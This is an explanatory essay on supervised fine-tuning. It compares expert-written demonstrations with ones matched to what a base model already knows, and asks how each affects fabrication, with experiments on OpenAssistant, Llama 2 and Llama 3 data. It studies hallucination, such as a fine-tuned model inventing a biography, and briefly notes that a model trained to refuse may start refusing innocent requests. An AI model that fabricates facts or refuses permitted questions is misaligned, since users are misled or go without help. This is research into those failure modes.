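# Truthful demonstrations versus demonstrations matched to what the model knows

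## How a true example answer can teach a model to make things up

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of what that writing says about the world, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may answer a question or continue with more questions, since both are natural continuations in ordinary text. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with an example answer for the model to imitate. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The obvious policy is to make the example answers true.

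One demonstration from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, shows a problem with that policy. The prompt is "what is dark matter", and the answer includes the correct claim that dark matter accounts for approximately 85% of the matter in the known universe. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could produce that figure unaided. They asked for it in five different wordings and took two answers to each. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, rather than of its matter alone. One answer also put ordinary matter at about 5%. Together, those two percentages imply that dark matter is about 84% of all matter (27 parts out of 32), but none of the ten answers gave that figure.

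A data builder who keeps the 85% trains the model on a claim it cannot recall, while deleting it removes the answer's only number, which is correct. Changing it to "27% of the matter" would suit this model but be wrong. A physicist could make the 27% correct by restating it as a share of mass and energy, but only after reading the ten answers. The OpenAssistant contributor could not have read them, having written about two years before this model existed.

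### What the training rewards

To see how a correct number could do harm, one needs the quantity that SFT minimizes. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the example answer. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability in light of the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

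If the model gives every target token a probability near 1, the loss is near zero. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the loss. The sum includes only the answer tokens, so the prompt still serves as context but adds nothing to the loss. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a paper on physical reasoning in AI agents, writes this with a mask of ones and zeros. It also divides by the number of tokens counted, which only changes the scale.

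This is maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting probabilities to data. It means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. The best-fitting probability of heads is 17/20, which we can calculate without knowing why the coin behaves that way.

The SFT loss has no term for whether a claim is true or whether the base model had already learned it. Raising the probability of "85" from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is using something it learned in pretraining or has only shifted toward a number that is typical for this sort of question.

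The reward is equal, but the size of the push varies between training steps. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, shows that each step makes the target token more likely and every other token less likely, in proportion to that other token's current probability. The push on the target is one minus its current probability, measured on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A target token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one that it gave 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

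*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes the same thing in more alarming terms, as reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches, with the reward multiplied by one over the model's own probability for the answer. That weight becomes enormous when the probability is very low. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) corrects this by showing that the weight is cancelled, on average, by how rarely the model would have produced the token, and that the push on the scores stays bounded. SFT still pushes hardest on the tokens to which the base model gave the lowest probability. Many of those will be unusual phrasing, which is harmless, but some will be facts the model never learned.

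### The argument from imitation

The worry is older than its application to chatbots, and it concerns imitation in general. Suppose a demonstrator knows some fact $h$ that the imitator lacks, and that the demonstrator's answer $a$ depends on it, with probability $P(a \mid h)$. The imitator never observes $h$. The closest it can come to the demonstrator's behavior is the average over everything $h$ might have been:

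$$P(a) = \sum_h P(a \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an answer from this average amounts to picking a value of $h$ at random, according to how plausible each value seems, and then answering as though one had looked it up. The perfect imitator of an expert thus guesses the missing fact and carries on with the expert's confidence, because the expert really did know and the demonstrations contain no trace of doubt. Nothing in the output marks the guess. (A model that knows more than its demonstrator has the opposite trouble, and learns to act less informed than it is.)

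John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the point to chatbots in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to the news site The Decoder, he described the pretrained network as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi", and that fact is in the graph, the model learns the habit of giving correct answers but no new information. If a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo", but that fact is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer when it does not know. Ideally, the demonstrations would draw on what the network knows, but the people who write them usually can't find that out.

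Goldberg's longer version of the argument separates two cases. If the model knows the answer, SFT strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact, as intended. If the model doesn't know the answer, SFT still trains it to give that answer. The model may memorize that one pair, which does no harm but little good, since the aim was to improve answers to questions outside the training set. Or it may learn more generally to give answers it has no knowledge to support, in which case better generalization makes the outcome worse.

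His readers objected, and one asked why SFT would not simply add the missing fact, as pretraining does, if training adjusts every weight in the network. Sometimes it will, but Becker and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model learns a fact reliably only when the fact appears in many places in its training data, and SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data. Their own runs went over each demonstration five times, which is little training on a fact that the model failed to learn in pretraining.

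A second reader pointed to a chart in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and said it showed that SFT models fabricate less than both base models and models trained further by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Another reader replied that the lead over the reinforcement-learning models was small and held only at the largest size. The chart is evidence against Goldberg's stronger conclusion, that pure SFT cannot produce truthful models and reinforcement learning must take over, but not against the narrower claim about unknown facts. SFT could reduce fabrication overall by getting the model to attend to the question, even if the unknown claims among its targets make fabrication more likely. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies only what the model sees on questions it cannot answer and keeps the rest of the training the same.

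Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran one. They begin from a more exact account of what the model learns in Goldberg's second case. It may fail to fit the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce the loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to receive. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution over answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

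$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$. For SFT, the solution is the frequency of each answer among those examples. As with the coin, a predictor that cannot tell one case from the next does best by matching the overall rate.

The test used Llama 2 7B and a set of trivia questions, TriviaQA. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling twelve answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first trained on the true answer to every question. The second trained on true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third, a control, trained on "I don't know" equally often, but regardless of familiarity. On new questions, the first two did well when the material was familiar.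 As it grew less familiar, the first gave more wrong answers, while the second gave more refusals (answers in which a model says that it does not know or cannot answer). The control's refusals were unrelated to what the model knew.

So the unfamiliar examples influence what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model on one-line trivia. But the comparison is only between true answers and "I don't know" labels. It doesn't cover leaving the unfamiliar examples out, which is what a data builder who deletes the 85% would be doing.

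The blind guess is easy to recognize in longer answers. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the original OpenAssistant answers and asked the fine-tuned model for a biography of Maja Jager. Jager is a Danish archer, but the model described a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm in 1989, who won a television talent show, came tenth at Eurovision and worked with the Red Cross. An automatic fact-checker counted one true claim and 21 false ones. The answer has the usual contents and order of a biography, but nearly all of it is fabrication, meaning false claims that a model states as fact. The literature mostly calls this hallucination. A single case cannot show that unknown claims in the training data caused the fabrication, but this output is what we would expect if the argument is right.

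### True and known are separate properties

Whether a claim in a demonstration is true is a separate question from whether the base model knows it, meaning that the model can recall it reliably. The two are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues found examples of all four combinations when they probed Qwen3-4B-Base.

| | Known to the base model | Unknown to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Dear Prudence" is a song performed by the Beatles (10 of 10 answers agree) | Dark matter is about 85% of the matter in the universe (0 of 10) |
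| **False** | The lyric "The sun is up, the sky is blue" comes from U2's "Beautiful Day" (10 of 10) | Lwów became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 (1 of 10) |

Builders can't directly observe whether a claim is true or whether the model knows it. In practice, they replace "true" with "supported", meaning that outside evidence confirms the claim, and estimate "known" from the model's answers or its confidence. The line between known and unknown is also less sharp than the table suggests. The model gave the correct version of the last example, that Warsaw became the capital in 1596, in seven answers out of ten, and whether that counts as known depends on the threshold.

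No one disputes the use of demonstrations whose claims are true and known to the model, and no one wants demonstrations that assert falsehoods. But a demonstration can match the model and still be false. In the U2 example, crediting the lyric to U2 would fit this model, though the line is from "Dear Prudence". A builder who gets matching answers by copying the base model's own output will therefore copy its settled mistakes too. According to The Decoder, Schulman warned of a different kind of harm, that training on incorrect answers can lead a network to withhold information.

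That leaves the dark matter cell, where two reasonable policies differ. The writer of an expert demonstration gives the best true answer they can find, regardless of what the model knows, and so keeps the 85% figure. A matched demonstration includes only claims that the model being trained is judged to know, so it leaves the figure out. Becker and colleagues' matched version of the answer retains the sentence that defines dark matter and drops the one with the figure.

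### Which prompts raise the problem

Goldberg sorts requests to a language model into three kinds, and the dilemma arises mainly with the first. Knowledge-seeking prompts, such as a question about the common causes of flu, call for a true answer from the model's own memory. Text-grounded prompts, such as requests to summarize a report, translate a paragraph, or find a population figure in an article, supply the facts, so a demonstrator who uses them is not drawing on anything the model lacks. Creative prompts ask the model to invent something, such as a story or a poem.

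The line between tasks that need stored knowledge and tasks that don't is slightly blurred. Becker and colleagues observe that writing a haiku takes knowledge of the form, its three lines and syllable counts, which a model can lack just as it can lack a date. A single answer can also mix claims that need stored knowledge with claims that don't. When the researchers split the OpenAssistant demonstrations into about 64,000 separate claims, 38% needed no stored knowledge because they were matters of context, opinion or general reasoning. The other 62% did need it, and for those a data builder has to decide whether to match the demonstration to what the model knows.

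Some think the builder should write the best true answer available, whatever the model knows, because demonstrations are meant to provide correct and useful content. Others would limit each demonstration to what the particular model knows, so that SFT never rewards a guess. A third group would keep the true answers but change the training. In the scheme Goldberg sketches, the model writes its own answer, a scorer compares it with the human one, and the model learns from the score.

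## What developers tell the people who write demonstrations

Three projects from 2022 and 2023 published accounts of what they asked demonstration writers to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta selected and supervised writers for a chat model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) includes the guidelines for the volunteers who built the collection, among them whoever wrote the answer about dark matter. All three projects wanted true answers, but their published instructions contain much less about where writers should get their facts and almost nothing about what the model already knows.

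| | May writers look facts up? | May they write "I don't know"? | What do they learn about the model's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| *Llama 2* | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| *OpenAssistant Conversations* | Yes, and they should rely on credible sources | Not ruled out; rankers place it above a wrong answer | Only that some information, such as today's weather, is out of an assistant's reach |

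### How truth ranked against other aims

OpenAI told its contractors to work out what the user wanted, skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and take account of unstated aims such as truthfulness. When labeling training data, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness if these conflicted. When judging the finished InstructGPT models, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this, Ouyang and colleagues write, "is what we really care about".

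The researchers' reason for ranking helpfulness first had more to do with harm than with facts. Their example of a conflict is a user who asks for something potentially harmful. Putting harmlessness first would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, which they left for later work. Applications differ in how much risk they can accept, and a model that learns to refuse some instructions may start refusing innocent ones. But read literally, the ranking also covers facts, so a contractor choosing between a fuller answer with a doubtful date and a less complete one without it would have had some reason to choose the fuller one.

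How the contractors handled such cases is hard to reconstruct, because OpenAI revised the instructions during the project and the paper's appendix on labeling prints only excerpts from the instructions for evaluators, not those for writing demonstrations. Evaluators had to favor the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could prefer the other one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. That rule helps with comparing two finished answers but gives little guidance to someone writing an answer and deciding whether to include a particular fact.

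Meta asked its writers for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. When a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, writers were to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness. Content managers then reviewed the answers, which had to be consistent with the earlier dialogue, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no grammar, spelling or other writing errors, and avoid unsafe content such as help with a crime. None of these four conditions concerns whether an answer's claims are true, so a well-written answer with a wrong date could have met them all. Applicants for the writing job took four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing, sensitive topics and agreement with Meta's own ratings. As Meta describes them, none tested whether an applicant could research a fact. Reviewers may well have corrected false claims they noticed,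 but the published process doesn't require them to check for any.

One of Meta's sample demonstrations shows how much factual content a review of this kind can miss. The writer composed both the prompt and the response, a poem to help remember the first ten elements. Goldberg would class the request as creative, yet almost every line of the poem makes a factual claim, such as that beryllium occurs in emeralds or that air contains more nitrogen than oxygen. These claims are true, but neither the writer nor the reviewer had any reason to find out whether the base model had learned them.

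OpenAssistant's guidelines are the most explicit about facts. Contributors should present only information that credible sources have verified, and should tell the user when something is unverified. They may not paste in unedited text from elsewhere, including ChatGPT. People who classify the answers should research whether they are accurate and skip any they can't determine. The guidelines encourage contributors to write prompts that someone might put to a search engine or a specialist. To answer these, a conscientious contributor would have to look things up.

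The dark matter answer is a good example of what these rules produce. Its 85% figure is supported, and the writer hedged it with "thought to". Writers who follow the guidelines well produce expert demonstrations, which probably include a fair number of claims that a small base model doesn't know, since the facts people need to look up are often less familiar.

### Whose ignorance "I don't know" records

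A writer who cannot answer a question may research it, skip it, or write "I don't know". The last option records the writer's ignorance rather than the model's, so teaching a model to admit ignorance this way is less simple than it looks. A base model trained on an enormous amount of text may be able to recall the fact the writer lacks, in which case the demonstration trains it to refuse a question it could have answered.

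Kang and colleagues trained a control model on refusals chosen without regard to what it knew, which is the extreme case of mismatch. Human writers would probably match refusals to the model's knowledge better. Facts that are obscure to people are often rare in the pretraining data too, so the writers' gaps in knowledge should overlap with the model's. The harm from such demonstrations would depend on how much they overlap.

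*OpenAssistant Conversations* allows admissions of ignorance but doesn't encourage them. Its guidelines tell writers not to dodge a question unless answering would break another rule. People who rank the answers must place an admission of ignorance below a factually correct answer and above an incorrect one, so a writer with access to sources has reason to admit ignorance only when research fails. This ordering is sensible for judging answers by their content, but it treats a correct answer as best even if the model trained on it could only have guessed.

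Under the same guidelines, answers on risky subjects such as medicine, law or chemistry should remind the user that a language model can produce incorrect information. This warning depends on the topic and not on whether the model knows the answer, so a familiar fact about aspirin would get one while an obscure football result would not. A model that imitates these demonstrations could learn to sound cautious about medicine without getting better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge.

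Doubt can also be misplaced for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues gave evaluators the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" and told them that "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because it does not correct the question's false premise. A writer trying to be modest about the facts could easily write such an answer.

### Rules for a model and instructions for a writer

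As a rule for a finished model, "Say so if you don't know" applies to what the model learned in pretraining. A person given the same instruction while writing training data can only apply it to their own knowledge. A developer's documents about how its model should behave are therefore weak evidence about how its demonstrations are written.

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT include a rule of the first sort. For one run of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers began the prompt with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain of the answer. The InstructGPT models then tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, and the original GPT-3 did this less well. The researchers gave this instruction to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that any contractor wrote "I have no comment" in a demonstration.

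When a model writes its own training data, a rule about how the model should behave can also be a rule for writing demonstrations. Meta used a technique called context distillation, in which developers put an extra instruction before the user's prompt, collect the model's answer, and then train the model to give that answer without the extra instruction. One of Meta's instructions was that, when in doubt, the model should point out what is problematic in the question instead of replying "I don't know". This instruction was meant to make answers safer and had no connection with obscure facts, but it shaped the demonstrations directly because the model that received it also wrote the answers.

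Some developers now publish specifications of how their finished models should behave. A rule that the model should admit uncertainty sets a goal but leaves open whether to use expert demonstrations or ones matched to what the model knows. To meet that goal, the developer might limit demonstrations to claims the model knows, add refusals for questions it gets wrong, or leave the demonstrations unchanged and reward good answers later.

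### Model-written answers take over

Instructions to human writers matter less if humans write few of the demonstrations, and the human-written share fell sharply over these years, at least at Meta. OpenAI's SFT set for InstructGPT had about 13,000 training prompts, and contractors wrote the demonstrations. Most were short. For prompts the contractors had written themselves, half the demonstrations were 18 tokens or fewer, which is enough for only a claim or two.

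Meta stopped collecting written examples for Llama 2 after 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 human examples with answers from the model they had already fine-tuned and found the model's answers often competitive. They decided to devote more of the annotation effort to having people compare answers. Those comparisons were for reinforcement learning on human ratings, which uses a second network, called a reward model, that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

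By the time of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models generated most of Meta's fine-tuning data. In a method called rejection sampling, the researchers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from their latest chat model and used the one a reward model chose as the demonstration. They added "small amounts of human-curated data" and synthetic data for particular skills, including more than 2.7 million examples for code. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual supervised fine-tuning data. People still wrote prompts, compared answers and sometimes edited the one they preferred.

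It might seem that a model's own answers must match what it knows. They come closer than an expert's would, but rejection sampling only needs the model to produce a claim once, not reliably. Suppose a model gives the right date for some event in one answer out of ten. The chance that at least one of 30 independent answers contains the right date is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

and with 10 answers it is still about 65%. If the reward model picks a correct answer, the resulting demonstration contains a true date that the model usually gets wrong. In that respect it resembles an expert demonstration, although no expert wrote it. If the reward model picks a fluent wrong answer instead, the demonstration teaches a fabrication.

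*Llama 2* describes a precaution against a related mismatch. Meta's researchers built the reward model from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. They reasoned that a difference in knowledge could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations. But if a date is missing from both models, the reward model still has no good way to pick the right one out of 30. The published instructions to human writers include no similar precaution for the gap between a person's knowledge and a model's. Developers also train smaller models on a larger model's answers, which creates another gap.

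### The factuality procedure for Llama 3

Llama 3 is the clearest published case of a developer adjusting fine-tuning data to what a particular model knows. Meta's researchers adopt the principle that post-training, their term for all training after pretraining, should make a model "know what it knows" and not add knowledge to it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* they set out six steps:

1. The researchers take a passage from the pretraining data.
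2. They prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. They sample several answers to that question from Llama 3.
4. Llama 3, acting as a judge, scores each answer for correctness, using the passage as the reference.
5. It also scores each answer for how informative it is.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and incorrect, Llama 3 writes a refusal.

The results are training data that encourage the model to answer questions when it knows the answer and to refuse when it is unsure. Suppose a passage says that dark matter makes up 85% of all matter, but the model, like Qwen3-4B-Base, answers 27% every time it is asked. The judge would find each answer informative because it states a number, but incorrect because the number doesn't match the passage. The new demonstration would pair the question with an admission that the model doesn't know.

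The researchers don't explain the reason for every step. Using pretraining text means that the model has at least had a chance to learn the fact, and it provides a reference for checking the answer. The informativeness score presumably separates fabrications from vague answers, which assert too little to need a refusal. Llama 3 can grade its own answers because it is given the passage when it does so. Comparing an answer with a text takes much less knowledge than answering from memory, so the model can recognize an error that it would itself have made.

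As in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the matched refusals depend on the model's own failures, which a human writer cannot see.

The procedure's weakness is that steps 4 and 6 only test whether the model disagrees with one passage, which may be wrong. If the model had learned the true figure from better sources, the judge would mark its answers incorrect and the procedure would train it to refuse. Meta's researchers acknowledge that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent, so they collected a limited set of labeled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. On other topics, the procedure treats the passage as correct.

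Meta's description of the procedure leaves out several details that another developer would need, including the number of answers per question, the cutoff for "consistently", the wording of the refusals, and how many refusals went into training. Meta doesn't explain how it handled a question that the model got right three times in ten. The description also doesn't compare models trained with and without this data, so it doesn't show how well the procedure worked.

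The procedure also operates on whole questions, and Meta's researchers do not describe searching the rest of the fine-tuning data for unknown claims inside longer answers. They did filter that data for quality, using a Llama 3 checkpoint to rate general English examples for accuracy, instruction following, and tone. They kept examples that got top marks or scored in the reward model's top quarter. A filter for accuracy should let true but unknown claims through, but a model that rates accuracy from memory could mark down a true claim it never learned. If that happened, the filter would unintentionally push the data toward known claims, but only weakly, since a high reward model score was enough to keep an example.

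Meta's report dates from July 2024, so it isn't evidence of what developers do more than two years later. The general method now appears in textbooks. Hanada recommends asking a model the same question in different wordings and, if it doesn't reliably answer correctly, training it to say "I don't know". He also recommends that fine-tuning data be factually accurate and comprehensive. This advice to readers isn't evidence that any particular laboratory follows it.

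### What a writer would need in order to match a model

A developer could tell writers to include only what the model knows, but no writer could follow that instruction from the prompt alone. Even the researchers have only indirect evidence of what the model knows. Ouyang and colleagues say they measured truthfulness rather than honesty because measuring honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to infer.

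The dark matter answer shows that a writer's intuition would be little help in predicting what a model knows. Its two sentences contain eight claims that depend on stored knowledge. When Becker and colleagues questioned Qwen3-4B-Base, at least eight of its ten answers supported each of seven claims, but none supported the eighth, the 85% figure. Nothing in the wording marks that claim as difficult, and a physicist might consider it the most basic number in the subject. Dropping whatever seems obscure wouldn't solve the problem, because it would remove obscure facts that the model knows and keep common ones that it doesn't.

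People who rank answers already see some of the evidence that matching requires. OpenAI showed its InstructGPT contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and Meta's Llama 2 annotators compared two. Someone who sees a model give four different dates for one battle has good reason to think it doesn't know the date. But these answers came from fine-tuned models, sometimes more than one, so they are imperfect evidence about the base model. The annotators were also asked to choose the best answer, not to work out what the model knew. Meta's Llama 3 annotators came closest to writing with the model's answers in view, since they could edit the answer they preferred. But an annotator who improves an answer by adding a missing fact may be adding the kind of claim that matching would leave out.

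A tool for writers would have to supply this evidence while they are drafting the demonstration. It could test the base model on each claim in the draft, as Becker and colleagues did for finished demonstrations, and show the writer either the model's answers or a flag marking each claim as known or unknown to the model.

Full answers are more informative than a flag. Seeing the repeated 27% would let a physicist reword the sentence around a figure the model has. A flag would only mark the 85% as unknown, and the writer would probably delete it. But full answers take longer to read. With ten answers to each of the eight claims, the writer of those two sentences would have 80 short answers to read. Flags would reduce that to eight marks, but somebody would have to choose the threshold.

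The writer would still need outside sources, because a tool that checks only what the model knows would accept the model's consistent mistakes, such as the U2 lyric. The tool would also need access to the base model that the developer intends to train, so it wouldn't work for a collection like OpenAssistant's, which was written for use with any model. For a developer working on its own model, the main parts already exist. Meta used automatic question writing, repeated sampling and automatic comparison to produce refusals for Llama 3 without human writers.

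## The case for writing the best true answer

The guidelines for OpenAssistant's volunteers amount to a policy of expert demonstrations, but they contain no argument for it over the alternative. The closest thing to a defense comes from two commenters on Goldberg's essay. saetlan asked Goldberg why a model would learn to lie when its supervisors know the true answer and train it toward that answer. rama100 took up Schulman's film example and pointed out that training on "Solo" makes the model more likely to say "Solo" next time, "which is what we want". Neither made a full case, and anyone who wants one has to build it from evidence that researchers collected for other purposes. Most of those researchers favor matching or a change in the training.

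The argument for expert demonstrations is that they teach fuller answers, that people can check and reuse them, and that they don't inherit a model's mistakes. They also contain fairly few claims the model doesn't know, and those may do little harm if training stops early.

### Fuller answers

People who ask a chatbot about a drug or a building usually want a correct answer with the relevant details, and demonstrations teach the model how much detail to give. When Becker and colleagues matched the OpenAssistant answers to Qwen3-4B-Base, the answers they kept fell from 18.5 claims to 16.5 on average. They then asked a model trained on the original answers and a model trained on the matched ones to describe 500 real-world entities. When both models answered, the first gave an average of 17.1 true claims and the second gave 13.8.

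The matched model also refused 55 of the requests, including one about Lovenox, a brand of the blood thinner enoxaparin. The other model answered that request with a paragraph that would have taught a patient something about the drug. It contained 21 claims, and an automatic fact-checker found support for all of them.

But false claims fell too, from 4.5 per answer to 2.6, a larger proportional drop than in true claims. Most of the refusals also gave up less than the one about Lovenox. In 31 of the 55 cases, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true, and in only eight were at least 70% true. Someone reading a fluent paragraph can't tell which details are false, so counting only the true claims overstates how useful the extra detail is.

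### Facts that people can check

Any physicist can check the 85% figure for dark matter in a textbook, but what Qwen3-4B-Base knows has to be estimated, and the estimate depends heavily on the rule used. By default, Becker and colleagues counted a claim as known if at least two of the five questions about it drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By that rule, the model knew 79.4% of the claims that need stored knowledge. For the same model and claims, the figure rose to 84.7% when they ignored contradictions and fell to 53.6% when they required two supporting answers to each of at least three questions.

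Individual verdicts can also be wrong. Of the 8,199 claims that the default rule marked as unknown, 1,575 had no contradicting answers. One was the claim that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. The automatic judge did not accept eight of the ten answers because they had "language models" or "NLP models" without the word "large".

Still, an imperfect estimate of what a model knows can be good enough to act on. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could answer them. In every fine-tuning run that used a single category of question or the natural mixture, the model got at most 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions right. Sorting the questions this reliably required 170 sampled answers per question, and the correct answers were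 only a few words long. Checking whether an answer is true can also go wrong, since sources disagree and go out of date, but another person can correct those errors without access to the model.

A true answer also stays usable when the model changes, whereas a developer may have to redo matched answers for each new model. Becker and colleagues could use the OpenAssistant answers with two base models that didn't exist when the volunteers wrote the answers. The same answer can still affect models differently, though, drawing on stored knowledge in one and training another to guess.

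A developer could also have both kinds of answer by keeping the expert answers as a master copy and removing claims from them to make matched versions, as Becker and colleagues' method does with human answers. Someone would still have to write the best true answer, so the disagreement is only over whether the model should train on it unedited.

### Mistakes that matching can keep

Matching demonstrations to what a model knows can preserve its settled mistakes, such as crediting the Beatles lyric to U2. This happens most easily when the base model writes the answers. FLAME, a method Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the human answer with the base model's output wherever a prompt calls for factual knowledge. When Becker and colleagues tried FLAME on the OpenAssistant prompts, evidence supported 73.0% of the resulting model's claims about real-world entities, compared with 76.6%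 after training on the original human answers.

Matching by deletion is safer because it starts with a human answer and is meant only to remove claims. For the lyric, it removed the correct attribution to "Dear Prudence" and left a refusal. The refusal contains nothing false, but it doesn't teach the model who wrote the song. The original answer at least pushes the model toward the Beatles.

Training on true answers may not be enough to correct an established mistake. The model has to learn a fact that contradicts what it already recalls, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches such facts slowly.

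### A small share of the claims

Becker and colleagues tested two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo 3 7B. By the default rule, the models knew 79.4% and 80.7%, respectively, of the claims that need stored knowledge. If we also count claims that need none, only about 13% of the claims in the OpenAssistant answers were unknown to the Qwen model. Someone who favors expert demonstrations could reasonably ask whether that share justifies rewriting a whole collection.

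These percentages depend on the rule used to classify claims, and under the strictest rule nearly half of the knowledge-dependent claims would count as unknown. About two thirds of the answers contained at least one unknown claim, so most of the collection trains the Qwen model on something it can't reliably recall. This training may also affect more than the facts being taught. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which learning new facts made the words of their answers more probable even in unrelated contexts.

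Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the small share matters. Matching raised the proportion of supported claims in the Qwen model's biographies from 36% to 56%. Some of that gain came from the 302 refusals in the matched data. When the researchers limited the training data to 100 refusals, the figure was 44%, still a clear improvement on the original answers.

### Stopping before the model learns the unknown facts

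Any harm from claims the model doesn't know may depend on how long the model trains. This finding, from Gekhman and colleagues, is the best experimental support for keeping expert demonstrations.

They tested the base model on short factual questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", using ten different prompts per question, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. A question counted as unknown only if all 170 were wrong, so the model did not necessarily answer "known" questions reliably. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown ones, and tested the fine-tuned models on new questions.

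The models learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped then, deleting the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the models reproduced every training answer, the unknown examples lowered accuracy, and a larger number of them lowered it further. The accuracies on new questions, in percent, were as follows:

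| Training questions | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Natural mixture, about a third unknown | 43.5 | 41.8 |
| Only facts whose most probable answer was sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |

With early stopping, the natural mixture scored within 0.1 points of the best set, although it had not been filtered for what the model knew. Even after 50 epochs, its score had fallen by less than two points.

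Later work confirms the pattern but suggests that the safe period can be short. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts that it always got right and 8,000 that it never did. Its accuracy on other facts that it had always got right peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed high and ended near 96%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the loss, but the developer would have had to measure factual recall during training to know when to stop.

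Someone training a chatbot may choose the stopping point by another measure. In a more realistic run on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, Kaplan and colleagues selected the fourth epoch based on how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers. By the end of training, the model's factual accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest level that any of their runs reached. That comparison doesn't show how much of the loss had already happened by epoch four. Gekhman and colleagues had warned that early stopping may work less well when a model trains on many tasks with different best stopping points.

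Long answers may be harder to protect from unsupported claims. Becker and colleagues trained for only five epochs, and the mix of known and unknown claims still mattered. Evidence supported 52% of the claims in a model's biographies when it knew all the knowledge-dependent claims in its training answers, and about 39% when it knew half. Epochs aren't directly comparable between datasets, and the researchers did not look for the best stopping point, so the result is a reason for caution about short training runs in general but does not directly test early stopping.

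Early stopping also protects the model by keeping it from learning the facts the expert looked up. The demonstrations may still teach it to give full, well-organized answers, but it won't have learned the 85%. Defenders of expert demonstrations therefore can't both rely on early stopping to prevent harm and claim that the same training corrects the model's mistakes. To get both, a developer would have to change the training itself, as Kaplan and colleagues propose.

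Another problem is that Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether a model could still answer questions it had known before fine-tuning. Questions it had never known counted as wrong throughout, however confidently the model answered them. So the finding that unknown examples were harmless under early stopping doesn't rule out the harm described in the argument from imitation, where the model learns to guess when it doesn't know. It could pick up that habit well before it memorized any particular fact.

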